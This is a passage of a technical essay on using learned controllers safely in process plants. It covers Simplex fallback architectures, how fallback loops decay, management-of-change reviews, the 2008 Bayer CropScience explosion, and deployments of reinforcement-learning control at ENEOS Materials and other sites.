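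*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented Simplex as a way to upgrade factories and defence systems while they are running. It describes a plant whose research department had improved the yield and quality of a product and proved the method on a pilot plant. The line manager blocked the change because the technician who wrote the control program had left, and the last attempt to modify the code had stopped the whole process. Simplex was meant to make such changes possible by containing the damage from mistakes in the new software.

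Their procedure for replacing a piece of software starts with a stage like prediction mode. Once the new unit's output has settled, the system turns that unit on and the old one off. If several units change together and one switch fails, the system can return to the old units automatically. After a successful switch, the old unit "can now be destroyed". A process plant has good reason to keep the old controller much longer, because a new one that starts smoothly in June may still fail in its first winter. The design does allow for a permanent safety unit where the equipment would not fail safely without one.

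Sha and colleagues also divide a plant's states into operational states, mishap states that cause damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. They define the safety margin as the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap state. This margin can be larger than the range from which the old controller can recover. For example, if the reactor normally stays within 14 degrees and damage starts at 35, the margin is 21 degrees, but the old controller can recover from only the first 6 of those degrees.

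In one demonstration, a computer balanced an upside-down pendulum while audience members put bugs into its control software. Sha and colleagues report that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the design to the deposition of thin films from vapour in semiconductor manufacturing.

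Sha argues in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that the monitor only needs to check that the state resulting from the new controller's command stays within the stability margin. It does not have to judge whether the command is a good one, which may be impossible. He gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight control software is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should fly the aircraft only where the secondary controller could keep it stable.

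Researchers now use Simplex to contain learned controllers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the trusted controller need not do everything the learned one does. In a refinery, the trusted controller could run the unit at lower output and profit, as long as it keeps the unit safe.

The hard part is finding the recoverable region. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that an estimate that is too large is unsafe, while one that is too small makes the monitor switch too early. For the reactor, a boundary of 25 degrees would make the monitor switch too late, and a boundary of 10 would often make it switch off the new controller for no reason. Jäger and colleagues calculate the regions of several trusted controllers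 in advance and let the monitor choose among them. They tested this on a mobile robot that follows a path under a learned controller. The system stayed safe when they injected faults, and the monitor took at most 4.13 milliseconds to decide. But the calculation for the robot involved only two state variables, its distance from the path and its heading error. A controller for a crude oil unit has dozens of controlled variables, which makes the same calculation far harder.

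Designs also differ on whether the new controller may regain control after a switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) describes the traditional version, in which the trusted controller keeps control permanently, and a newer one that can hand control back to the neural network. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026), which deals with robots weighing several tonnes, warns that repeated switching can undo progress on the task, because the learned controller's actions may set the robot back before the recovery controller takes over.

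### How a fallback decays

All these designs depend on a fallback that works. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, propose a method for deciding whether a learned policy is safe enough to use. Their "deployment contract" must name a fallback, such as a PID controller or a cautious MPC, which runs the process whenever the evidence about the policy is inconclusive. They reason that wrongly deploying a policy can violate safety limits, whereas declining to deploy it loses only some performance. That was reasonable in their simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, where, unlike in a real plant, the fallback did not age.

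The PID loops directly below an MPC run all day, so their faults may be noticed. The loops that the MPC replaced, such as the level loop in the two-column example, may sit idle for years while valves wear and engineers modify the equipment. Suppose fouling reduces the reactor's extra cooling from 2 degrees per minute to 1.4. The boundary of the recoverable region then moves from 20 degrees to 14, and a monitor that still uses the old boundary will switch too late. Full cooling from 15 degrees used to bring the reactor back to normal in 14 minutes, but now the reactor trips after 28. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that, in general, a physical failure can change a system's behavior so much that the original Simplex design no longer works.

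Poor tuning can be worse than fouling. For each degree of error, the reaction heats the reactor by an extra 0.1 degrees per minute, so the old loop must add more cooling than that to bring the temperature back. Suppose the loop was designed to add 0.15 degrees per minute of cooling for each degree of error, but years ago someone halved the gain because the measurement was noisy. The loop now adds only 0.075, so it cannot stabilise the reactor, whatever the starting temperature, even though the cooling equipment works perfectly.

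Some fallback controllers already performed poorly before the MPC was installed. *Untapped Advanced Control Capabilities in Modern Distributed Control Systems* (2020) reports that many plants design their MPCs to compensate for deficiencies in the regulatory loops. When such an MPC is turned off, operators are left with the deficient loops. Forbes and colleagues consider monitoring the PID loops a prerequisite for monitoring the MPC, and say that companies underestimate how much these loops affect the MPC.

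*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement that engineers verify the backup controller in advance, and relies on checks while the system is running. Plants could also test the fallback by switching off the new controller for a few hours every quarter, in steady conditions and with an engineer present, and comparing the results with the performance engineers recorded before installing it. This would also give practice to operators who rarely run the unit by hand. However, a test in steady conditions shows little about how the old loops would cope with a large upset, so it makes sense to include a few small setpoint changes and to repeat the test at high and low feed.

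Even a well-maintained fallback fails if it relies on the same faulty sensor as the new controller. Suppose the reactor's thermometer reads 7 degrees low. The monitor receives a reading of 15 degrees when the reactor is at 22, so it switches too late, and the old controller then adds too little cooling because it uses the same reading. The monitor, like the trip, needs its own thermometer.

The new controller can also take the plant to an operating point that the old one cannot hold. Suppose a product may contain at most 1.5% impurity, and under the old loops the impurity was normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The operators aimed for 1.1%, two standard deviations below the limit, and the product exceeded the limit about 2% of the time. The MPC halves the standard deviation, so they can raise the target to 1.3% and still exceed the limit only about 2%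 of the time. If the MPC then shuts off and the old loops take over at 1.3%, the product will exceed the limit about 16% of the time.

Bumpless transfer makes this problem harder to notice because it keeps the current values. The fallback should therefore start from the current setpoint and move it gradually back to 1.1%. There is usually time for that with an impurity, but there may not be with a temperature or pressure close to a trip. Engineers then have to apply the Boeing rule and keep the new controller at operating points that the old one can hold. This gives up part of the new controller's benefit, unless the engineers improve the old loops first.

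## Reviewing a change before the plant restarts

When a plant installs a new controller, its operators need new procedures and training, and the existing interlocks may have to act in situations their designers never considered. Plants therefore review a proposed change before they make it, which is called management of change. They then do a pre-startup safety review, in which they inspect the modified unit before they start it.

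### What the American rule requires

The US regulation *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119) requires both reviews for processes that hold at least a set amount of a listed chemical or, with some exceptions, at least 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid.

The employer must have written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities. Before any change, these procedures have to address five points:

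- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any modifications to the operating procedures
- the time period the change needs
- the authorisation it requires

For a new MPC, the technical basis would include the plant test and the model. The time period matters for a trial, because a change the plant approved for three months should not become permanent just because nobody switched it off. The employer must also train the affected operators and maintenance staff before start-up and update the plant's documents.

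The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. A technician can replace a failed thermocouple with another of the same type and range without a review. A thermocouple with a different range needs a review because it could change when the PID loop treats a high reading as bad. *Replacement in Kind* (2020), by the insurer AXA XL, explains that a large site does so much maintenance that its review system would soon break down if every job counted as a change.

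The pre-startup safety review applies to new facilities and to modifications significant enough to change the plant's process safety information. This information is the written record of the plant's chemicals, technology and equipment, including safe operating limits and interlocks. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, describes the record as a necessary resource for the reviewers. Before hazardous chemicals enter the process, the reviewers must confirm that the equipment matches its design, that adequate procedures are in place and that every operator involved has completed training. A modified facility must also have met the requirements for management of change, and a new one needs a process hazard analysis, a systematic study of what could go wrong.

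The two reviews therefore have different triggers. A new MPC is a change in technology, so it needs management of change. If it moves setpoints only within the existing safe limits, the process safety information may stay the same, in which case the rule may not require a pre-startup review. A plant still has good reason to hold one, because the operators will need to learn new screens and a new fallback.

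### Acceptance tests and signatures

Engineers test the control equipment itself in two steps. For the factory acceptance test, at the supplier's premises before delivery, they feed simulated measurements into the system and check that each display, alarm, interlock and control loop responds as specified. The site acceptance test follows installation at the plant, with the real sensors and valves connected. It can reveal faults that the factory test cannot, such as crossed wires, wrong measurement ranges and valves that move the wrong way. The international standard IEC 62381 covers both tests.

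These tests mainly check a system against its specification. If the specification leaves out a condition, such as starting the unit with an empty vessel, the tests will probably leave it out too.

CISA and its partner agencies recommend testing AI in a similar order. Plants should start on infrastructure built for testing, then move to more realistic systems that include real control hardware. They should continue on the production system only after sufficient testing elsewhere.

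The American rule doesn't say who must sign a change. It leaves that to the employer's own procedures, and practice varies. A plant might divide the signatures like this:

| Document | What it confirms | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Change request | The reasons, hazards, time period and new procedures are acceptable | Control engineer proposes, process safety engineer reviews, operations manager authorises |
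| Factory acceptance test | The system meets its specification with simulated signals | Supplier and the plant's control engineer |
| Site acceptance test | The system works with the real sensors and valves | Control engineer, maintenance and operations supervisor |
| Training record | Each operator has understood the change | Trainer and operator |
| Pre-startup review | The unit, its procedures and its people are ready | Operations, maintenance, engineering and safety, then the operations manager |

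It helps if the person who authorises the start is not the one under pressure to meet the restart date. The signatures also mean little if nobody has done the checks they are meant to confirm.

### The explosion at Bayer CropScience

On 28 August 2008, a pressure vessel exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia. The unit was restarting after a long outage in which Bayer had replaced the vessel and the control system. One worker died that night and another 41 days later. The county's emergency director advised more than 40,000 people to shelter indoors for over three hours. The fullest account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011).

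The unit made methomyl, an insecticide. Late in the process, a second solvent made the dissolved methomyl crystallise, and centrifuges separated the crystals from the liquid. Distillation then recovered most of the solvent and left a residue containing up to about 22% methomyl. This residue went to the vessel that exploded, a 4,500-gallon (17,000-litre) tank called the residue treater. There, heat broke the methomyl down until no more than 0.5% remained, and the plant burned the liquid as boiler fuel.

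Methomyl gives off heat and gas as it decomposes, and it decomposes faster when it is hotter or more concentrated. The treater was safe only if the methomyl decomposed about as fast as it arrived. Operators therefore had to fill the vessel to about 30% with clean solvent, circulate it and heat it to 135 °C before letting in any residue. Interlocks kept the feed valve closed if the liquid was too cold or not circulating, or if the pressure was too high.

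A rough calculation shows why the solvent had to be hot. A 30% fill is 1,350 gallons. On the day of the accident, the residue flowed in at about 1.5 gallons per minute, or 90 gallons per hour. If residue with 22% methomyl had entered cold solvent at that rate and none of it had decomposed, the concentration would have been

methomyl after one hour = (90 × 22%) / (1,350 + 90) = 1.4%

Bayer's procedure warned that heating the vessel could start a runaway reaction if it contained more than 1.3%.

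The restart began before the new Siemens distributed control system was ready. The operating procedure was an unsigned draft, watermarked the previous November, that lacked operating details for the new system. Engineers had not verified that all the controls and instruments worked. The new screens used different units for some measurements, so operators attached conversion charts to the console, but some of the charts they needed had not been made yet. One operator told investigators that they were "pretty much guessing" when they first started the process.

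Two valve faults made things worse. Someone had left a valve out of a solvent line during the outage, so solvent flowed in much too fast. A broken valve on a cooling-water line then upset the solvent balance further. The methomyl stayed dissolved in the wrong mixture, so when operators opened a centrifuge and found no crystals, they concluded that the reactor had not made any methomyl. Laboratory samples showed up to 4% methomyl in a liquid that should have contained about 0.5%, but the staff did not review the results. Meanwhile, the methomyl in the residue rose to as much as 40%.

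The procedure also called for a run with solvent alone, to check the instruments and controls. The staff flushed other equipment with solvent but skipped this run on the residue treater, and later could not say who had decided to skip it. At about 4 a.m., an operator opened the feed valve by hand and began feeding residue into a nearly empty, unheated vessel. The temperature interlock would have prevented this, but the operators had bypassed it. The programmers had also left the circulation interlock bypassed.

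The night crew did not tell the day crew that the feed had started, so nobody took the treater's daily sample. When an operator started the circulation pump at 6:14 p.m., the vessel was about 30% full and its contents were at 60–65 °C. The temperature then climbed for nearly four hours. The operator believed the heater was working, but its steam valve was closed and the heat was coming from the decomposing chemicals.

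A high-pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25 p.m. The operator suspected a blocked vent, a familiar problem on the old vessel, and sent two colleagues to look at it. He also switched to full cooling. The vessel exploded eight minutes later. Investigators estimated that it had contained at least 40% methomyl, while its pressure relief could handle only concentrations below 2%.

Bayer had carried out a pre-startup safety review without directly involving operators or other specialists. For the new vessel, the reviewers filled in an eight-page checklist, marking each item "yes", "no" or "not applicable". They marked "yes" for adequate operating procedures, although the procedure did not yet cover the new control system. They also recorded equipment checks as complete, although one valve was missing and another was broken. They noticed that the start-up lacked adequate technical support and made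 two people responsible for arranging it, but set no deadline.

### What the new control system contributed

Bayer had installed the same make of control system a year earlier on a sister unit, which turned methomyl into an insecticide called Larvin. Before that start-up, a Bayer engineer and a contractor trained the operators in four formal sessions. The operators practised on a simulator and had specialists on hand during the start-up. By spring 2008, the operators were proficient.

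Many of the same people also ran the methomyl unit, so management decided they did not need another formal course. Operators could practise on the new console during the upgrade but did not have to. The contrast suggests that training helped, although the two installations also differed in other ways. The methomyl process was much harder to control, and the operators had taken more than a year of use to become proficient with the Larvin system. The success of the first installation may have harmed the second, because it led managers to underestimate the task.

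The new system contributed to the accident. Poorly tuned loops, uncalibrated instruments and unfamiliar screens distracted the crew and made it harder to keep the solvents in balance, which raised the concentration of methomyl in the residue. A programming error also closed the valves to both the heater and the cooler when the controls changed from heating to cooling, which stopped the circulation about 12 minutes before the explosion. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, this error did not cause the explosion, since even full cooling could not have stopped the reaction by then. Engineers could have found the error in an acceptance test by raising a simulated temperature through the setpoint and watching both valves.

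Operators were bypassing the interlock before the new system was installed. The treater's original minimum temperature was 85 °C, but early runs showed that this was too low, and later studies led Bayer to raise it to 135 °C. Engineers added a heater, but operators said it reached only about 130 °C. Some operators therefore bypassed the temperature interlock at each start-up, opened the feed valve 5 to 10 °C below the minimum, and let the decomposing methomyl supply the remaining heat. This worked as long as the vessel already held plenty of hot solvent, but when they bypassed the interlock in August 2008, the vessel was cold and nearly empty.

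The new system required a password for such a bypass, and the operators did not have it. Supervisors often stayed logged in so that operators could make the change anyway.

We can separate these causes by imagining the accident without each of them. Suppose Bayer had kept its old control system, but the crew had still bypassed the interlocks and fed residue into a cold, empty vessel. Even at the usual 22%, the methomyl concentration would have been 17 times the level in the procedure's warning. If the new system had caused the same trouble but the interlocks had been active, the feed valve would have stayed closed, and Bayer would have lost production while its engineers corrected the solvent mixture. The bypass was therefore the more direct cause, although the new system made the residue more dangerous and the crew less likely to notice the danger.

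A good management-of-change process could have dealt with the weak heater years earlier. Opening the feed below the minimum temperature was a change in procedure, and reviewers would have had to ask why operators needed it. Engineers could then have fixed the heater or studied whether a lower limit was safe.

Bayer's 2005 hazard analysis also missed the problem, because the team assumed that the interlocks would always be active. The team covered 37 parts of the process in 12 days, working about six hours a day, which left less than two hours for each part on average. The 2008 review of the new control system did not analyse a bypass either. Investigators had recommended revising the procedure for bypassing interlocks after an explosion in the same unit killed a worker in 1993.

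Between 2004 and 2007, Bayer had also replaced its shift supervisors with self-directed teams, and one of these teams decided to restart. The Board concluded that the reorganisation contributed directly to the causes of the accident. The American rule does not list staffing among the changes that need a review. However, the law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter if I Don't Run a Refinery*, points to a 2009 government memorandum that describes when personnel changes do need one. The memorandum could apply to a plant that installs a better controller and then runs the unit with fewer people.

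### Where control-system errors begin

Careless commissioning contributed to the Bayer accident, but an older British study, HSE's *Out of control* (2003), suggests that it does not cause most control-system failures. HSE analysed 34 incidents that involved control systems and assigned each to the stage where its main cause arose. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Stage where the main cause arose | Share | Incidents |
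|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

The table shows only where errors began, and commissioning can also catch errors from earlier stages. The last row is therefore not a reason to spend less on commissioning. Mistakes in specification, design and installation account for 22 of the 34 incidents, or 65%. All of these mistakes were present at startup, and commissioning was the last planned chance to find them.

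The study also leaves out every error that commissioning caught, because those errors caused no incident, so its table cannot show how effective commissioning is. Suppose commissioning catches nine out of ten specification errors and every error it misses leads to an incident. The 15 incidents in the table would then mean that there were 150 errors and commissioning caught 135 of them. The table would look the same if there had been only 15 errors and commissioning had caught none.

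Some specification errors are hard to find at this stage, since engineers who test a system against a faulty specification will repeat its mistakes. Trials on the real process, with experienced operators present, are more likely to reveal them. At Bayer, for example, the treater's safety depended on the concentration of the incoming residue. The hazard analysis called for regular samples, but the equipment had no point where operators could take them. An operator who tried to take one would have noticed this immediately.

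The other 12 incidents arose after commissioning, through later changes or operation and maintenance, so no initial trial could have prevented them. This is a good reason to repeat the relevant commissioning tests after each significant change.

The percentages are weak evidence. With only 34 incidents, the 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 20% for installation and commissioning, and 9% to 38% for later changes. These intervals are valid only for a random sample, and the incidents were not randomly sampled. The analysis also dates from 1995, although HSE maintains that its findings remain valid despite later advances in control technology.

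Assigning one main cause to each incident is also somewhat arbitrary. The Bayer explosion could be classified under design because of the heater, changes because of the new control system, commissioning because of the skipped solvent run, or operation because of the bypass.

### When a retrained model is a change

A learned controller can change without anyone touching the equipment. Engineers might retrain it because the feed has changed, then load a new file of weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network responds to its inputs. The new file runs in the same software and controls the same valves, so it may look like a replacement in kind. The American rule's paragraph on managing change does not mention software, but it covers changes in technology, and the rule's definition of a replacement in kind is a useful test.

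Under that definition, the answer depends on the design specification. A thermocouple's specification covers nearly everything that matters to the plant, so two thermocouples that satisfy it are interchangeable. A learned controller's specification might list its inputs, outputs, limits and required average performance, but many different networks could satisfy it. Suppose two versions both hold a temperature within 0.2 degrees on average in tests. When the feed suddenly falls by half, a case the tests didn't include, one version closes the steam valve by 5% and the other opens it by 2%. The two versions are not interchangeable, even though both meet the specification.

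If a server fails and an engineer loads the same weights onto a new one, that is a replacement in kind. The engineer can confirm this by replaying stored measurements and checking that the outputs match the old ones.

New weights count as a change even if they were trained on the same data. Training usually involves some randomness, so a second run can produce a policy that acts differently, especially in states that are rare in the data.

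New training data is a larger change because it alters the technical basis of the controller. If engineers retrain a controller on the most recent six months of data, and those months exclude winter, its average performance may improve while its handling of cold weather gets worse. The engineers also have to update any check that switches to the fallback when measurements leave the range of the training data.

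A new version from the vendor can be the hardest change to review, because it may alter several things at once. Besides the weights, it might change how the software filters its inputs, what limits it uses by default or how it responds to a failed sensor. CISA and its partners advise plants to demand explicit details of a product's AI features in the contract, and to keep control over when those features are on. The contract could also bar the vendor from installing an update until the plant approves it.

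The strongest objection to reviewing every retraining is that there would be too many reviews to do carefully, which is also the reason for exempting maintenance. A plant that retrained ten controllers every week would need 520 reviews a year, and its staff would soon approve them without reading them. The plant could avoid this by matching the depth of each review to the size of the change.

For a routine retraining, engineers could run the old and new versions on a fixed library of past plant states, including upsets, and compare their actions. If the versions differ by more than 1% of valve travel in 40 of 10,000 states, an engineer can examine those 40. Engineers could then test the new version in simulation and run it briefly in prediction mode. The change would need a full review if the differences were large or if the retraining had altered the controller's inputs or limits. The comparison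 would miss differences in states outside the library, so the plant would need to add new upsets as they occur.

A controller that keeps learning while it runs is harder to review, because its weights would change between reviews. Ordinary MPCs also correct their forecasts at every run, but engineers approved the correction method at the start and know exactly what it can alter, so plants do not need to review each correction.

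The same reasoning could apply to a learned policy if its design restricts what learning can change. With the 14-parameter recipe for the simulated polymer reactor, for example, the original approval would cover any new values within a certified set of safe combinations. Nobody can define such a set for the thousands of weights in an ordinary neural network, so the plant would have to freeze the weights between reviews or limit the network's output so that it stays safe whatever the network learns.

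### Official guidance on AI in plants

Japan has guidelines specifically for AI in refineries and chemical plants. The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes published the second edition of its *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* in March 2021. The council wrote the guidelines because plant owners were unwilling to give AI important tasks without an accepted way to assess its reliability.

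The assessment starts with what the whole system has to achieve in use. For example, a system that detects early signs of equipment trouble has to warn operators early enough to prevent an accident, without sending so many alerts that checking them takes too much time. The plant derives requirements for the machine-learning component from these goals. It assigns the component one level for avoiding risk (0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1) and another for performance (0, 1 or 2). Together, the two levels determine how strict the requirements for the data, the model and its upkeep are, on a scale from 1 to 3.

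In the guidelines' example, the early-warning system has a risk level of 0.1 and a performance level of 1, so it has the lowest set of internal requirements. The developers must collect data from the whole range of normal operation, but data from abnormal operation is optional. This is understandable, because plants have few records of serious faults and an early-warning system can learn what normal operation looks like. But without abnormal data, the developers cannot measure how many faults the system will miss.

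The second edition brings AI closer to a plant's existing reviews. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* explains that the new edition clarifies how the assessment relates to two standard methods of hazard analysis, HAZOP and FMEA. In HAZOP, reviewers consider what would happen if each flow, temperature or pressure departed from its intended value, while in FMEA they consider how each component could fail. A companion document from the agency (2021) summarises seven real assessments, two of them for AI that optimises plant operation.

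The guidelines require a model's accuracy to be maintained, and they include a template for recording each assessment. A plant could fill in the template again after retraining the model and compare the two records. The comparison would be good evidence for a change review but could not replace it, because two versions of a model can reach the same level and still act differently.

The Japanese guidelines build on a general quality guideline from the research institute AIST. A later edition, *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*, requires risk assessment throughout a system's lifetime. Japan also has voluntary guidelines for business use of AI in general. The OECD's policy database lists version 1.2, from March 2026.

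The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners warns of model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate because its input data differ from its training data, and notes that changes to the production process can have a similar effect. The agencies advise plants to keep refining their models with new operating data and to validate them in simulation before deployment. They also advise plants to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control and to include the AI's failure modes in their safety procedures.

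These recommendations are voluntary and do not settle when a retrained model needs a formal change review. The agencies suggest putting an advisory AI's recommendations through the plant's change management process, but this checks the advice, not the model. Their advice to update models continually could conflict with careful review unless the plant has a quick procedure for small updates. The agencies also say that current international AI standards are mostly suited to office and business computing.

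The international standards bodies ISO and IEC address safety functions separately, in technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (January 2024). The report sorts AI by how it is used and by how well engineers can justify the technology. Uses range from making automatic decisions within a safety function to running in a separate system that cannot affect one. Existing functional safety standards are enough for some AI, other kinds need additional methods, and no known set of methods is sufficient for the rest.

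Under this scheme, a learned optimiser raises far fewer difficulties if the plant keeps it completely separate from the safety instrumented system. A retrained version still needs review, because it may place more frequent demands on that system. TR 5469 sets no requirements, but ISO and IEC have since begun work on a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that is meant to add them.

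## Learned controllers already running in plants

Several plants now run learned controllers. Some move valves in closed loop, while others only advise an operator. The fullest public account is about a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, where a learned policy has controlled two valves for more than four years.

### The butadiene column at ENEOS Materials

ENEOS Materials, which belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022, makes synthetic rubber. One raw material is butadiene, which a distillation column separates from other hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. Waste heat and steam heat the column, and operators try to use as much waste heat as possible because steam costs money. They also have to keep the liquid level in the column steady, since fluctuations can harm the product. Rain or snow can disturb the column by suddenly changing the outside temperature.

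Operators used to manage the balance by adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The plant had tried and failed to automate the valves with its DCS and with advanced process control. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, said the company chose this column because it did not want to replace PID or advanced control where they worked well.

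Yokogawa, which supplied the plant's control system, proposed the trial in 2020, and a Japanese government programme for industrial safety subsidised it. Managers from the two companies already knew each other from the committee that drew up Japan's guidelines on AI in plant safety.

### How the algorithm learns

The algorithm is called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). Yokogawa developed it with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018 and first tried it on a simulated vinyl acetate plant. In 2019 it controlled the water level in a training rig with three tanks.

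"Factorial" in the method's name means that the policy has a separate part for each valve. If ten valves can each take five positions, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations to compare, but with separate parts there are only 50 positions to compare. With two valves, the reduction is only from 25 to 10. "Kernel" means that the method estimates the value of a move in a new state from its value in similar states.

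"Dynamic policy programming" changes the policy gradually. In simplified form, each update follows this rule:

new probability of a move ∝ old probability × e^(η × estimated value of the move)

Suppose a policy can open a valve by 1%, leave it still or close it by 1%, and starts with equal probabilities. The estimated values of these actions are 1, 0 and −1. With η = 0.5, the probability of opening rises from 33% to 51%. With η = 3, it would rise to 95%. A small η therefore keeps one bad early estimate from dominating the policy, which helps when the algorithm must learn from few trials.

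### From the simulator to the valves

The team trained the policy on a simulator of the column. Engineers then checked its actions against live data and past operating data, including data from periods when something had gone wrong. Another check was whether veteran operators were satisfied with the policy's instructions (Yokogawa, 2022). If the engineers could not explain the policy's behaviour or saw no clear energy benefit, they went back to training it.

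For the next six months, operators reviewed the policy's proposals and entered the ones they accepted into the DCS by hand. This was practical because the process was slow. Adjusting two valves every 15 minutes takes 192 entries a day, which the operators were already making.

The team closed the loop on 17 January 2022. Fixed rules limited what the policy could do, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed in service, and the operators could switch the policy off. The companies had also planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned. The policy ran for 35 days, and the plant shipped the product.

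After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for most of a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023. By 2026, Sakura reported more than four years of operation without problems related to the model. Yokogawa has since made AI functions a standard part of its control system, CENTUM. Yokogawa's Japanese press release *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced that sales of CENTUM R7.02 would start on 19 November 2026.

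### What the steam saving measures

The companies report that the policy uses 40% less steam than manual control. In a footnote, Yokogawa (2023) explains that this compares only with the steam the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that was a fifth of the column's steam, for example, the column's total use fell by 8%.

Manual control is a reasonable baseline for the plant because the policy replaced it. But a comparison with manual control cannot show whether the saving required machine learning. Part of the saving may come from adjusting both valves together and more often, which a better conventional scheme might also have done. The plant had earlier tried and failed to automate the valves, which is evidence against this explanation, but nobody has published a direct comparison between the policy and a newly designed MPC on this column.

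The announcement also does not explain how the companies allowed for changes in feed or weather. The plant could measure the saving more reliably by alternating weeks of automatic and manual operation under similar conditions.

All these figures come from the plant and its supplier, Yokogawa. Yokogawa also sponsored Control Global's article, which reports a talk that Sakura gave at Yokogawa's user conference. The plant's decision to keep the system is somewhat stronger evidence than any one figure, since it could have gone back to manual control if product quality had fallen or steam costs had risen. The decision is still weak evidence of how much other plants would save, because ENEOS Materials chose a column where people were doing a tedious job that conventional controllers had not managed, which left unusual room for improvement.

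The companies' accounts also differ on which policy ran after the shutdown. The 2023 announcement says "the same AI control model could remain in use" after modifications to the plant, and presents this as a sign of robustness. But according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a new version with higher stability started in April 2022. Perhaps the old version still worked and Yokogawa replaced it anyway. In that case, the year of results came from the new version, not the one tested in the 35-day trial.

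### Phone calls during the trial

Control Global reports that the 35-day run involved no manual takeover. The original announcement says only that it needed "basically, no human intervention". A member of the plant's staff later told Yokogawa that several operators had telephoned during the run to ask whether it was all right to stop the AI, which neither account mentions. They were nervous because the AI moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

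Yokogawa does not say in its account what the operators were told. If they were told to wait and see, the absence of takeovers reflects that advice as well as the policy's performance. The column did stay within its specification, and the operators may have been wrong to worry, but someone who asks permission to switch off a controller already thinks this might be necessary. Counting only takeovers in a trial misses this concern, so the plant should also log such requests and the state of the process at the time.

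The calls also show a weakness of the advisory stage. The policy's moves still surprised some operators after six months of reviewing its proposals, perhaps because they had rejected the stranger proposals or because the conditions that led to the surprising moves had not occurred during that time.

### People as the fallback

The plant's staff told Yokogawa that they were not worried about the trial because they could stop the AI and return to normal DCS operation. In normal operation, however, an operator had adjusted these two valves by hand. The fallback therefore depends largely on operators' skill, whereas an MPC falls back to PID loops.

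In early 2022, operators still had recent practice in that skill. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, they would have adjusted the valves about 140,000 times over the next four years, but the policy has done nearly all of that work. Bainbridge's argument that skill fades without practice applies directly here, particularly to operators who joined after 2022. Staff say they learn from watching the policy, and these newer operators can too, but watching gives them no practice at balancing the column during a snowstorm. The regular manual practice that Bainbridge recommended would use some extra steam.

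As a second fallback, the plant can always reload the current version of the policy while it develops a better one. This protects against a bad update, but not against a sensor failure or a process state that neither version can handle.

The staff want to narrow the variation in liquid level from 5% either side of the target to about 2%. They also hope to use the method in the polymerisation plant downstream, which they expect to be harder.

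### Closed-loop control at Fadhili

Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia also uses FKDPP in closed loop. The controllers run a unit that washes acid gases, such as hydrogen sulphide, out of natural gas with an amine solution. Steam then heats the solution to drive off the gases so the plant can reuse it.

Yokogawa (2025) trained several coordinated agents on a simulator, assessed their reliability and connected them to the plant's existing control system and its safety functions. It introduced them in three phases, adding sections of the unit until the agents controlled the unit's core process. This resembles closing an MPC's loops one at a time. Gradual introduction matters more when several agents share a unit, because one agent's moves disturb the process the others control.

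In October 2025, Yokogawa reported 10–15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less electricity use and far fewer manual interventions. It called these initial results and said a detailed evaluation was still under way. Steam and amine use would also fall if the unit removed less acid gas, so a full evaluation would have to compare the purity of the treated gas too. Yokogawa reported a more stable process but gave no purity figures.

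### Advice at Evonik Oxeno

Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical producer, uses learned models only to advise. Its COMPAS system is in use at Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. One application is separating 1-butene, a chemical raw material, from similar hydrocarbons.

The engineers built a physical simulation of the process and checked it against operating data. They then simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained AI models to reproduce the results. The original simulation can take hours, but the trained models help COMPAS recommend within seconds an efficient way to run the plant. The recommendation appears on a dashboard, and the operator decides whether to follow it.

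This approach gives the models data on conditions the plant has rarely or never experienced. However, the models also inherit any mistake in the simulation, and the comparison with operating data can expose such a mistake only under conditions in which the plant has operated.

In November 2026, Evonik reported that steam use per unit of product had fallen by about 6% in the first applications, and its team hopes for long-term savings of 9–18%. The saving comes partly from running closer to the product specification, where the plant used to keep a safety margin. The 6% figure depends on both how good the advice was and how willing operators were to follow it. Recording which recommendations they rejected, and why, would help separate these two effects.

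### A proof of concept at Borouge

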